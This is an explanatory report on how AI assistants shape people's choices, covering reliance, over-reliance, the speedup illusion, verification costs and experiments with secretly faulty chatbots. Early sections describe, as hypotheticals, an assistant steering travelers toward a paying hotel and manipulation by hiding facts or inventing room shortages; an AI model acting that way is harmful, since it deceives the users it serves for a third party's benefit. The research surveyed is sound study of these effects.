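# How AI assistants shape human choices through ease of access and commercial incentives

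## What it means for an AI system to influence a choice

An AI assistant answers questions or carries out tasks for the person using it. It is built on a language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are similar. People use assistants to draft emails and look up facts. They also ask them which laptop to buy, whether a rash needs a doctor and where to stay on holiday, and the replies affect what they do. That effect comes partly from the quality of the advice, partly from its convenience, since it is cheap, quick and always available, and partly from the commercial interests of the companies that supply it.

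A woman in Chicago needs a hotel for four nights in May in Lisbon, a city she has never visited. A booking site would show her several hundred places, and carefully comparing just ten would take most of an evening. That evening is her search cost, meaning the time, effort or money she needs to find and compare options herself. She asks the assistant on her phone instead, which begins a process with five steps.

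1. She has an assistant within reach. It came with the phone, say, and costs nothing to use. That makes it a default, meaning the tool that responds, or the option that takes effect, if a person does nothing.
2. She asks it. Plenty of people with access don't. When Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, assigned 216 university students to work on quizzes with ChatGPT-4 in the fall of 2023, 34 of them never used it on a single problem.
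3. She accepts the answer. The assistant suggests a hotel near the river, with two alternatives underneath. Checking what it says about price, noise and distance would take time too (her verification cost), so she books the top one.
4. She comes back. The hotel is fine, and on the next trip she asks about restaurants as well, then about travel insurance. A year later she has stopped opening booking sites.
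5. The company earns money from the exchange. It may come from her subscription or from an advertiser: ChatGPT carries ads, and a report on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), describes OpenAI's plan to add pictures of sponsored goods to them.

The way a company makes money from an assistant affects every earlier step in how people use it. A company that earns more when people ask more often has a reason to put the assistant on their phones and to make a second question as easy to ask as the first.

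### The terms

An assistant influences a traveler's choice if she books a hotel she would not have booked without it. Nobody can observe what she would have booked otherwise, so researchers either record people's answers before and after they see advice, or compare people who had the advice with people who did not.

An assistant can also influence how a traveler decides without changing what she chooses. Suppose it suggests the same hotel she would have found through her own search. She books it without comparing hotels or having to work out whether she cares more about quiet or the view.

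Persuasion is influence through reasons or appeals that a person can see and weigh, such as telling a traveler that a hotel is a ten-minute walk from her meeting. Manipulation bypasses her judgment, for instance by hiding a fact she would care about or inventing a shortage of rooms. Philosophers disagree about where the line between them falls, including whether manipulation requires somebody to intend it, which is hard to determine for text from a language model.

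Much influence involves neither persuasion nor manipulation. If an assistant lists three hotels out of several hundred, the traveler will probably book one of the three, even though the assistant gave no argument against the others. The way options are presented, ordered and preselected is called choice architecture. Steering is narrower and means directing a user towards an option because it benefits the adviser or someone paying the adviser. An assistant can steer a traveler with true reasons if it shows only the ones that favor the paying hotel.

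Influence is the system's effect on a choice, while reliance is a person's acting on the system's output, whatever she thinks of it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behavior, and they point out that the two do not always match. A traveler whose phone battery is dying may book an AI system's first suggestion while thinking poorly of it. Another may tell a pollster that she trusts AI completely, then pass over its suggestions and book the hotel where her sister stayed.

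Over-reliance means following an AI system's output when it is wrong or when the person could have done better alone. Raees and Papangelis count only cases where the advice was wrong, which are easier to score in an experiment. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that was right.

Dependence is a lasting state in which a person does worse, or feels unable to act, without the AI. Researchers can't detect it from a single booking; they have to take the assistant away and observe how the person does. Dependence can develop even when the advice is good, so someone who received only correct answers for five years could still be helpless when the service goes down.

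### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Advice can be accurate or inaccurate, and a person can follow or ignore it. Advice about a hotel, for example, is accurate if its facts are true and the hotel fits what the traveler asked for.

| | She follows the advice | She ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is accurate | She gets a suitable hotel and saves an evening | Under-reliance: she may book something worse |
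| The advice is inaccurate | Over-reliance: she gets the wrong hotel | She escapes the mistake |

The row depends on whether the assistant's output is right, and the column on whether she acts on it. Experiments with deliberately wrong answers show that people do land in the bottom left, where they act on wrong advice. Engineers can shrink that cell by making the assistant more reliable, meaning right more often, but this doesn't in itself shrink the left-hand column, which includes all the advice people act on, right or wrong.

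In a hypothetical case, 1,000 travelers ask an assistant for a hotel, and 800 book the one it suggests, whether or not it is right. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, 240 people book the wrong hotel. If it is right 95% of the time, only 40 do, but 800 people still follow its suggestion. That number might well rise with accuracy, which Zheng and colleagues, in their survey of earlier research, list among the factors that affect how much people rely on a system.

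Influence matters even when the advice is good, because many choices have several good answers. Suppose five Lisbon hotels would suit the traveler equally well. Accuracy rules out the few hundred others but doesn't determine which of the five the assistant recommends. A quirk of the training data or a payment from a hotel chain could decide that, and a test of accuracy would find no error. The result hardly matters to the traveler, but it matters a great deal to the five hotels, particularly if the assistant recommends the same one to everybody who asks.

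An aligned AI system can still influence choices. Alignment usually means that a system's behavior fits the goals its developers or users intend, and a developer may intend its assistant to steer travelers towards a partner hotel. Even an assistant that faithfully serves a traveler's wishes has to put some hotel at the top of the list. Misalignment doesn't guarantee influence either, because a badly misaligned assistant doesn't affect any bookings if nobody consults it.

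The table leaves out the influence an assistant has by narrowing the options. A traveler may turn down the top suggestion and book the second one on the list, but the assistant has still cut several hundred options to three.

### How researchers measure it

The usual experiment asks a person for an answer, shows her some advice, and lets her answer again. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system, with the human as the judge. When the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

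weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Before asking the assistant, the traveler guesses that a decent room in Lisbon costs $120 a night. The assistant's figure is $200, and she revises hers to $180. Her weight of advice is (180 − 120) ÷ (200 − 120) = 0.75, which means she moved three quarters of the way to the assistant's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it fully.

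The measure works poorly when the first guess is close to the advice. If she had guessed $195 and finished at $205, a ten-dollar change would give her a score of 10 ÷ 5, or 2. If she had guessed exactly $200, the formula would divide by zero, and she would have no score even if the advice had made her certain of a number that was only a hunch before.

The weight of advice also doesn't show whether the advice made her estimate more accurate. It is 0.75 for her move from $120 to $180, whatever rooms really cost. If they cost $190, the move cut her error from $70 to $10, but if they cost $130, it raised her error from $10 to $50.

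For choices between options, the simplest count is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the advice, and it misleads easily. Picture 100 travelers choosing between two hotels, A and B. Sixty have picked A and forty have picked B when an assistant recommends A to all of them. Ten of the forty change their minds and nobody else moves. Agreement is now 70%, which sounds like a great deal of influence, although sixty of those people wanted A anyway. The switch rate is the share of people who change an initial choice to match the advice. Counted among the forty who had something to change, it is 25%; counted among everyone, 10%. (Published figures use both denominators, so it pays to check.)

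The override rate is the share of consulted AI answers that people reject. Here it is 30%, because thirty travelers saw the recommendation and stuck with B. A low override rate can mean that the assistant is nearly always right or that users have stopped checking its answers. Computing the rate separately for right and wrong answers distinguishes the two. The rate also excludes people who never consulted the assistant, so it falls if doubters stop consulting it, even though nobody has become more trusting.

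Careful measurement of this kind is still fairly rare. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and ended with 22 studies that used objective measures to separate good reliance from bad. Twenty of the 22 drew on novices, so there is little evidence on experienced professionals. Twenty also used a step-by-step procedure like the one described above, which makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice. The traveler had no hotel in mind when she picked up her phone, so there is no first answer to use in counting a switch or computing the weight she gave the advice.

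Zheng and colleagues ran into the same problem with students, who often consult an AI because they have no answer yet. They instead scored each conversation on four yes-or-no points: whether ChatGPT's reply was correct, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. In a conversation coded 0-0-1-0, for example, the student followed a wrong reply to a wrong answer. Twelve combinations are possible because the scheme counts every incorrect reply as irrelevant. Across 315 conversations, they found that reliance was low overall and that many students couldn't get much use out of the tool. These results date from 2023 and come from students who barely knew ChatGPT, so they are not a reliable guide to today's habits. The coding scheme remains more useful than the results because it can be applied to ordinary conversations.

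### How many people ask, and for what

The habits have spread. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. By the end of July it claimed over a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story from December, gives the latest count as more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. Gemini had 950 million monthly users in mid-2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. The ChatGPT and Gemini figures shouldn't be added together, because monthly counts run higher than weekly ones and many people use both products.

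Assistants are also taking on work that search engines used to do. Schwartz (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* that OpenAI's Adam Fry put ChatGPT's "search-like queries" at roughly one-fifth of Google's volume. Fry counted only questions that triggered a web search, and said finance and health made up a big part of them. As 凤凰网 points out, he did not explain where his number for Google came from, so the fraction is best treated as a company estimate.

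About half of U.S. adults now use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center report *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Polls for NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked adults how often they used AI in their personal lives. Between April and November 2025, the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%.

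The share of ChatGPT messages that seek help with a decision is unknown, and the best breakdown of use is a year and a half old. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a digest from the United Nations University, reports that in June 2025, 49% of messages were "Asking", meaning that the user wanted information or advice, and 40% were "Doing", meaning that the user wanted a piece of work such as a draft. The largest topic was practical guidance, at 29%, which includes tutoring and how-to advice. At 2.5 billion messages a day, "Asking" accounts for well over a billion. Not all of these involve a decision, since "Asking" includes questions about the capital of Peru as well as whether to leave a job. Some "Doing" messages also involve decisions, such as a request for a complete travel itinerary. The mix may have shifted since June 2025.

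The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, before the midterm elections. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who do this. In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, Van Green found that a smaller share, 8%, used chatbots for information about the elections. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since AP-NORC also counted people who only planned to use AI, and "AI" is a broader term than "chatbot". These are minorities, but 10% of adults is more than enough people to matter in a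 close race.

### What cheap advice gives people

People with money have long been able to buy advice from travel agents, accountants and lawyers. Many others had nobody to ask, or nobody available when they needed help. A tenant who finds an eviction notice on her door at eleven at night can now have an AI assistant explain it within a minute, in her own language, and can ask the follow-up question she would have been embarrassed to ask a stranger. According to OpenAI, roughly eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing for it.

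Even cautious estimates of the benefit to users are large. The economists Collis and Brynjolfsson used choice experiments to estimate that generative AI produced at least $97 billion in consumer surplus (the value people get beyond what they pay) in the United States in 2024, when far fewer people used it regularly.

The gain also depends on what a person would have done otherwise. The Lisbon traveler could have searched for herself, so the assistant saved her an evening. The tenant could not have read the notice without help. A housing lawyer who accepts a vague but correct summary of the notice and looks no further is over-relying on it, because the lawyer could have done better alone, but it is sensible for the tenant to follow the same summary.

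## Why people turn to AI even when it saves little effort

The tenant with the eviction notice asks an assistant because she can't make sense of the notice alone. Many other requests are harder to explain because the assistant saves so little effort. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name another word for "enjoy", with a chatbot just below the answer box, and 54% consulted it. In a separate group that only read the task, almost nobody wanted AI help with it.

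People turn to AI partly because thinking is tiring and they avoid it when they can, as they did before chatbots. They also misjudge how much time an assistant will save them. Some of its appeal, such as its price, has little to do with thinking.

### Thinking as a cost

Psychologists call people "cognitive misers" because people tend to use as little mental effort as a task allows. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measures this reluctance in money. As *Subjective (dis)utility of effort* explains, people choose between a demanding task for more money and an easier one for less, and the researchers look for the amounts at which a person has no preference. If someone is indifferent between $2.00 for the hard task and $1.40 for the easy one, avoiding the extra effort is worth 60 cents to them.

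The demanding task was the n-back, in which a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item n places earlier. The price of the effort rose with n. Psychologists call this effort discounting: people value a reward less when they have to work for it. They discount the reward more when the work is due soon. Johnson and Most (2022), in *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, had people imagine doing work for $20 immediately, in a day or in a month, and the $20 lost the most value when the work was immediate. An assistant on a phone is available when the work is due, which is when people most want to avoid it.

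Saving time is only part of the motive. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* describes experiments by Kool and colleagues in which participants preferred the less demanding option even though both options took the same time and were equally likely to lead to error. In a more recent experiment, people accepted physical pain to avoid mental work.

The word "miser" implies a fault, but another school of thought, resource rationality, treats the same behavior as good management. Attention and working memory are limited, so a sensible person saves them for the problems where they help most. Both accounts predict that people will hand off dull mental work, but they differ on whether doing so is a mistake. Under resource rationality, it is a mistake only when the person misjudges the effort and other downsides involved.

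### The delegation rule

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define offloading as physical action that reduces what a task demands of the mind. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Typing a question to a chatbot fits the definition too. The rule for when to do it is a comparison of costs. A person delegates a task if

expected cost of doing it alone > expected cost of using the tool

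Using an AI assistant and doing without one can each take time, mental effort and money, and each carries some risk of embarrassment or a bad result. Using the assistant takes more time and effort if the person means to check its answer.

Suppose the Lisbon traveler expects to spend three hours comparing hotels herself, or fifteen minutes asking an assistant and checking its suggestion. She should delegate, even if her estimates are off by an hour. But adding 27 and 56 takes seconds whether she does it herself or asks the assistant, so slightly misjudging either time could reverse her decision.

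Such misjudgments are likely because the rule depends on what people expect. In key points published by Neuroscience News in *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, Risko and Gilbert note that people decide whether to offload mental work partly by judging their own mental abilities, and that these judgments can be wrong. With an AI assistant, people also have to judge the tool.

### What people expect AI to save

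Yu and colleagues tested these expectations in three preregistered studies, whose plans they filed before collecting the data. The total sample was 2,691, although 307 people took part in two of the groups. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A person could finish any of the 24 tasks alone in under five minutes. The tasks came in easier and harder versions, such as adding two numbers or seven, or reviewing a water bottle in one sentence or five. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

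In an experiment, 498 participants each completed four tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group of 600, who only read the tasks and said how they would prefer to do them, chose AI for 33%. The gap was wider on the easy versions (38% vs. 20%) than on the harder ones (57% vs. 46%).

Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realize how much they use AI. But they compared different people, so they can't say that any individual misjudged her own use. The people who did the tasks also had a chatbot in front of them, while those who stated a preference did not. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from having a chatbot within reach rather than from poor self-knowledge.

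To measure time, the researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to work alone or with the chatbot and timed them with a hidden clock. They compared the results with what the group of 600 had predicted. Mental effort is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
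| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

Yu and colleagues say there is a speedup illusion whenever

predicted time alone − predicted time with AI > actual time alone − actual time with AI

People expected the AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved only 7.5, a saving that could be due to chance. They predicted their unaided time quite well, but using the AI took twice as long as they had expected. They predicted a saving of only about 11 seconds when the helper was another, highly intelligent participant, so their mistake was not a general optimism about getting help.

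To find out where the time went, the researchers split it up:

time with AI = writing the prompt + waiting for the reply + reading and using the reply

Participants spent an average of 48.7 seconds prompting and 37.6 seconds dealing with the reply. These two steps took up nearly all the time, so a faster model would have saved almost none. Participants pasted 41% of their prompts straight from the instructions.

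One of the easy tasks was to name the color that comes from mixing white and black. People who had to use the chatbot took 34.7 seconds longer than people who worked alone. With invented figures that roughly match this gap, a participant working alone might need 15 seconds to read the question, think "gray" and type it. With the chatbot, she might need 50 seconds: 25 for the prompt, 3 for waiting and 22 for reading the reply and filling in the answer. If she had expected to need 15 seconds alone and 10 with AI, then under the delegation rule she would have chosen the chatbot (15 > 10). She would have expected to save 5 seconds but lost 35, which meets the definition of the illusion.

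Across the easy versions, the chatbot slowed people by 10 seconds, from 60.2 seconds to 70.2. Across all 24 tasks, it saved people time on six, slowed them down on five and made no clear difference on the other 13. It saved the most time when people had to produce or work through a lot of text. With AI, the five-sentence review took 89 seconds less and editing a long passage took 81 seconds less, but naming one Olympic medalist took 31 seconds longer.

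The same team reports similar results in a second paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,237 participants appear to be a separate sample, because the group sizes (401 people predicted and 836 did the tasks) and some of the tasks differ. But the researchers, recruitment site, chatbot and most of the design are the same, so the paper is not independent confirmation. The speedup illusion appeared again, with tasks taking people almost a minute longer with AI than predicted. On easy tasks, however, people took about the same time with and without AI, so only the first paper's sample supports the claim that AI slows people down on such tasks.

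On a logic problem in the second paper, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but it slowed them down by nearly two. The chatbot gave wordy answers in formal notation, which one participant called "a bit abstruse" before asking for something simpler.

### Whether asking is a mistake

Yu and colleagues call much of this use inefficient. Their evidence on time supports that, but their evidence on effort is mixed. When people could choose whether to use the chatbot, those who did reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99). That comparison is weak because people who find a task hard are more likely to ask for help and would probably have reported more effort anyway. Random assignment removes this problem, and in the randomized study AI reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks, though by less than people had predicted.

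A person who spends ten extra seconds to avoid some thinking may be getting what she wants. Participants in Kool's experiments made a similar choice even when it saved them no time. If she is mistaken, it is in believing that she also saves time.

Participants also gave other reasons for their choices. Many said they had picked whichever way was faster, including both people who used the chatbot and people who avoided it. One participant had become anxious about getting an answer wrong and wanted reassurance. Some were curious what the chatbot would come up with, and one wrote, "I used AI because it was there." A participant who avoided the chatbot reported, "I am older than dirt, and can do math in my head". A favorable opinion of AI predicted whether people would use the chatbot, but how much they enjoyed thinking, as measured by a questionnaire, did not.

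### How one use leads to another

Using a chatbot for simple sums shows people how long it takes, so practice might correct the illusion. Yu and colleagues tested this with 592 more people. Some did two tasks with the chatbot, others did two tasks alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then got two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

People who had just used AI chose it again on 44.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. The latter group chose it about as often as the control group, so the difference came from using AI, not from practice working without it. People who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, although in this study too, people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer.

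The researchers see a risk of a feedback loop, in which people use AI, overestimate how much it saved them and use it more, perhaps losing skill along the way. Their experiment covers only one cycle within a single session, so it is unknown whether the effect would last even until the next day. Inertia could account for part of the effect. One participant explained, "I was already using the chatbot." Participants may also have taken the instruction to use a chatbot as a sign that the researchers approved of it.

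### Longer tasks

The tasks in these experiments took a minute or two, and the participants were paid for finishing and had no stake in a water-bottle review. Someone choosing a mortgage might think more carefully about when to ask AI, but might also gain far more from asking, because AI can save a great deal of time on long tasks. The experiments don't show how long a task must be before asking AI is worthwhile.

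Research on programmers shows how quickly that point can move. In the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. Yu and colleagues, among others, still cite that figure, but it describes tools that are long out of date. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

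METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers had begun to avoid the experiment. Each task had a 50% chance of being assigned to the group that couldn't use AI, and some people no longer wanted to take that chance for $50 an hour (the earlier study had paid $150). Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR treated this avoidance as a flaw in the data, but it is also evidence about how people decide to use AI, since these developers turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing rather than work without it.

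METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much AI had sped up their work. The median answer was three times. METR treats such answers with caution because developers in the 2025 experiment had overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points. The same workers put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR attributes the difference to easy access to help, which leads people to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for a project that hardly needs one. Under the delegation rule, the worker compares the effort of using AI with the much greater effort of building the dashboard herself, so she uses AI. But she would not have built it without AI, so using AI did not save her the hours that building it herself would have taken.

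Newer models save more time on hard work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it compares the two models but doesn't measure the total time AI saves. On tasks of this length, the minute or so it takes to write a prompt and read a reply hardly matters.

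### Price, waiting and embarrassment

Apart from any mental effort it saves, an assistant can also appeal to people because it is free for most users, needs no appointment and often comes with the phone. The best polling on these attractions is about health.

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. About a third, 34%, used chatbots for at least one of the eight health-related reasons on Pew's list. Getting information quickly was the most common reason, at 28% of all adults. Another 22% wanted information at little or no cost, and 18% wanted information on something they were uncomfortable talking about. As shares of the people who use chatbots for health, those figures come to roughly four in five, two in three and one in two. (Most people gave several reasons.)

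KFF, a health policy research organization, reports a similar pattern in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). It found that 32% of adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year, most of them for quick and immediate advice. Fewer users cited trouble getting care, with 19% naming the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI and 18% naming the lack of a regular provider.

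Young adults face these barriers most often. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, an analysis of the KFF poll, compares users under 30 with users aged 50 and over. In the younger group, 38% said a major reason they used AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of the older group. For cost, the figures were 29% and 12%. A 25-year-old without a doctor may otherwise get no advice at all, in which case a chatbot can be worth asking even if it isn't very good.

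Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and notes a similar pattern in chatbot use generally. The cost of seeing a doctor seems to matter a good deal to some of these users, but it doesn't seem to explain who uses chatbots most. People's reasons are also self-reported. A firmer test of price would be to charge some users and not others, then compare how many questions each group asked.

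*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. All 18 mentioned ease and convenience, while only three mentioned price. "I don't have to schedule an appointment and wait for that information," one said. Some also liked that the chatbot seemed compassionate and didn't judge them.

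In the same interviews, people held back when asking became riskier. Most participants accepted the privacy risk of sharing intimate details with a company's chatbot because they found the answers useful. Many would not ask about abortion, especially in states that ban it, where they feared that a record of the conversation could lead to prosecution. Asking about abortion took no more time or money than asking about anything else, but the possible consequences were much worse.

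### Asking without trusting

Distrust often doesn't keep people from asking AI for advice, so it can't be relied on to protect them from bad advice. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, only about a third of adults who had recently used AI for health information said they trusted its accuracy "strongly" or "somewhat", though some of the others may have had no firm opinion. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults who felt more excited than concerned about the spread of AI used chatbots for health, but so did 21% of those who felt more concerned.

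The delegation rule helps explain this. Trust matters to the decision because it affects how much harm a person expects from a wrong answer. Suppose she thinks a chatbot is right about rashes only 60% of the time. If asking is free and she can still call a doctor afterwards, she loses little by hearing its suggestion. Similarly, people can find a chatbot useful without trusting it much. In Pew's health survey, 95% of chatbot users found the information at least somewhat helpful.

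This reasoning depends on people going on to call a doctor. According to Texas 2036, 58% of adults who had consulted an AI tool about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health, 42% followed up with a professional. Some of those who didn't follow up presumably had a trivial question or no one to call.

People may also turn to AI because they trust their own ability to judge its answers. In an earlier KFF poll, half of AI users doubted that they could tell whether information from chatbots was true. In KFF's more recent polling on health information, most AI users were confident that they could. The questions and groups differed, so the results don't prove that attitudes have changed. But people who distrust an assistant may still use it, and see little need to check its answers, if they trust themselves to spot its errors.

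Fourteen of the 18 participants in a study by Kaleva and colleagues knew that a chatbot could give them false health information, and many of them compared its answers with other sources or discussed them with friends. Ten had made health decisions based on what they read, including changes to their birth control. Four made no attempt to verify the information, and one relied on the chatbot to check its own answers.

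## Why people accept the answer once it is there

A few people in Kaleva and colleagues' interviews accepted an AI's answer without checking it. This can be reasonable, because checking takes time and most answers from a good assistant turn out to be fine.

### When checking is worth it

A person gains from checking an answer if

(1 − believed accuracy) × loss from an error > verification cost

The left side is what she expects to lose by accepting the answer without checking it. Suppose a bad hotel would cost the Lisbon traveler $200 in taxis and lost sleep, and checking the assistant's suggestion would take twenty minutes, which she values at $12. If she thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time, she expects to lose 0.10 × $200 = $20 by skipping the check, so she should check. If she thinks it is right 97% of the time, the expected loss is $6, so she should book without checking. The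 two sides are equal when she thinks it is right 94% of the time (1 − 12/200).

Now suppose she believes the figure is 97%, but for hotels in Lisbon it is 80%. Her real expected loss is $40, so skipping the $12 check leaves her $28 worse off on average, even though she applied the rule correctly to the figure she believed.

Experience may not correct a traveler's estimate of how reliable the assistant is. If she books the hotel it suggests without checking, she learns only that the hotel was tolerable, and never hears about the quieter one around the corner. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) models many users who learn the truth about an AI only when they verify its answers, and otherwise form a noisier impression that leans towards optimism. A traveler who starts with too high an opinion of the assistant checks less, and so gets fewer chances to correct it.

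Travelers who know exactly how accurate an assistant is can still book the wrong hotel. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such travelers, who catch every error when they check, everyone checks if the assistant is 90% accurate. This takes $12,000 worth of their time, and nobody books the wrong hotel. At 97% accuracy nobody checks, and thirty people book the wrong one at a total cost of $6,000. The group is better off with the more accurate assistant, but it also has thirty cases of over-reliance instead of none.

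Real checks also miss some errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker's chance of catching an AI error as, for example, 1 − e^(−αs), where s is her effort and α is her skill at spotting errors. More effort always helps, but each extra bit helps less. The benefit of a check is proportional to the chance of catching the error. At 90% accuracy, a traveler who would spot only half of the bad suggestions gains 0.10 × 0.5 × $200 = $10 from a check that costs $12, so checking isn't worthwhile unless she can spot more of them. At 61%, she would gain $12.20. A small difference in skill can therefore separate people who always check from people who never do. The paper proves that sudden jumps of this kind are a general feature of delegation when checking takes effort.

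How much people check also depends on who bears the loss. If the traveler is booking for her employer, the wrong hotel might cost the company $1,000 but lead only to an awkward conversation for her, so she will skip checks that the company would gladly pay for. In the model, access to AI can make such a worker less valuable to her employer even though she behaves rationally.

### Experiments with a secretly faulty assistant

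Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s, Mosier and Skitka wrote about automation bias, the errors people make when they follow an automated aid that is wrong or miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Later research found that people also tend to do the opposite and abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Those aids mostly produced a number or a warning, whereas a chatbot can answer almost any question in fluent prose and give reasons.

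In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat such answers by secretly controlling whether the answers were right. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

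Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as often as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

In Study 1, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the problems right. Another 238 had access to it and got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was faulty. They consulted it on a little over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the faulty ones.

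The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people reach the faulty answer by themselves, so some who "followed" it would have given it without help, like the travelers who would have picked hotel A anyway. Comparing the two groups gives a better estimate of the harm. Faulty answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the problems where it was faulty. If its presence made no difference to people who didn't open it, faulty answers caused an error in about 27 of every 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By the same arithmetic, correct answers prevented an error in about 46 of every 100.

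People with the chatbot got about 51% of the problems right overall, slightly more than people without it. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but its correct answers helped more than its faulty ones hurt. That probably depends on the problems, because a faulty answer does little extra damage when most people would have made the same tempting mistake anyway.

The chatbot also made people surer of themselves. Their average confidence was 77.0% with access to it and 65.3% without, and it didn't fall reliably among people who had received more faulty answers. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found a similar effect on a more ordinary task, planning events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. The researchers randomly assigned people to see an AI-written plan or not, and those who saw one became more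 confident in the AI and in themselves. Every AI plan had a key step deleted by the researchers. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to overlook the missing step.

### How much people scrutinize an answer

Shaw and Nave observed what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as someone does with a calculator. When participants consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed its wrong answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7% of cases, participants rejected the wrong answer and gave the correct one, which Shaw and Nave counted as offloading. In the remaining cases, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong.

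This classification relies on the final answer, so a participant who read the explanation closely and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, as does one who copied the answer without reading further. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found the same gap across the wider field in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether people doubted it or tried to check it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites some direct evidence from an experiment in which people with access to AI checked facts less often when answering medical questions and also did worse. But Shaw and Nave's results on their own establish only that people adopt wrong answers, and how little they thought first is an inference.

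People who trusted AI more used the chatbot more and followed more of its faulty answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. People who enjoy effortful thinking did better on problems where the chatbot was faulty, but this may be mainly because they opened it less often. They weren't reliably better at rejecting its mistakes once they had asked.

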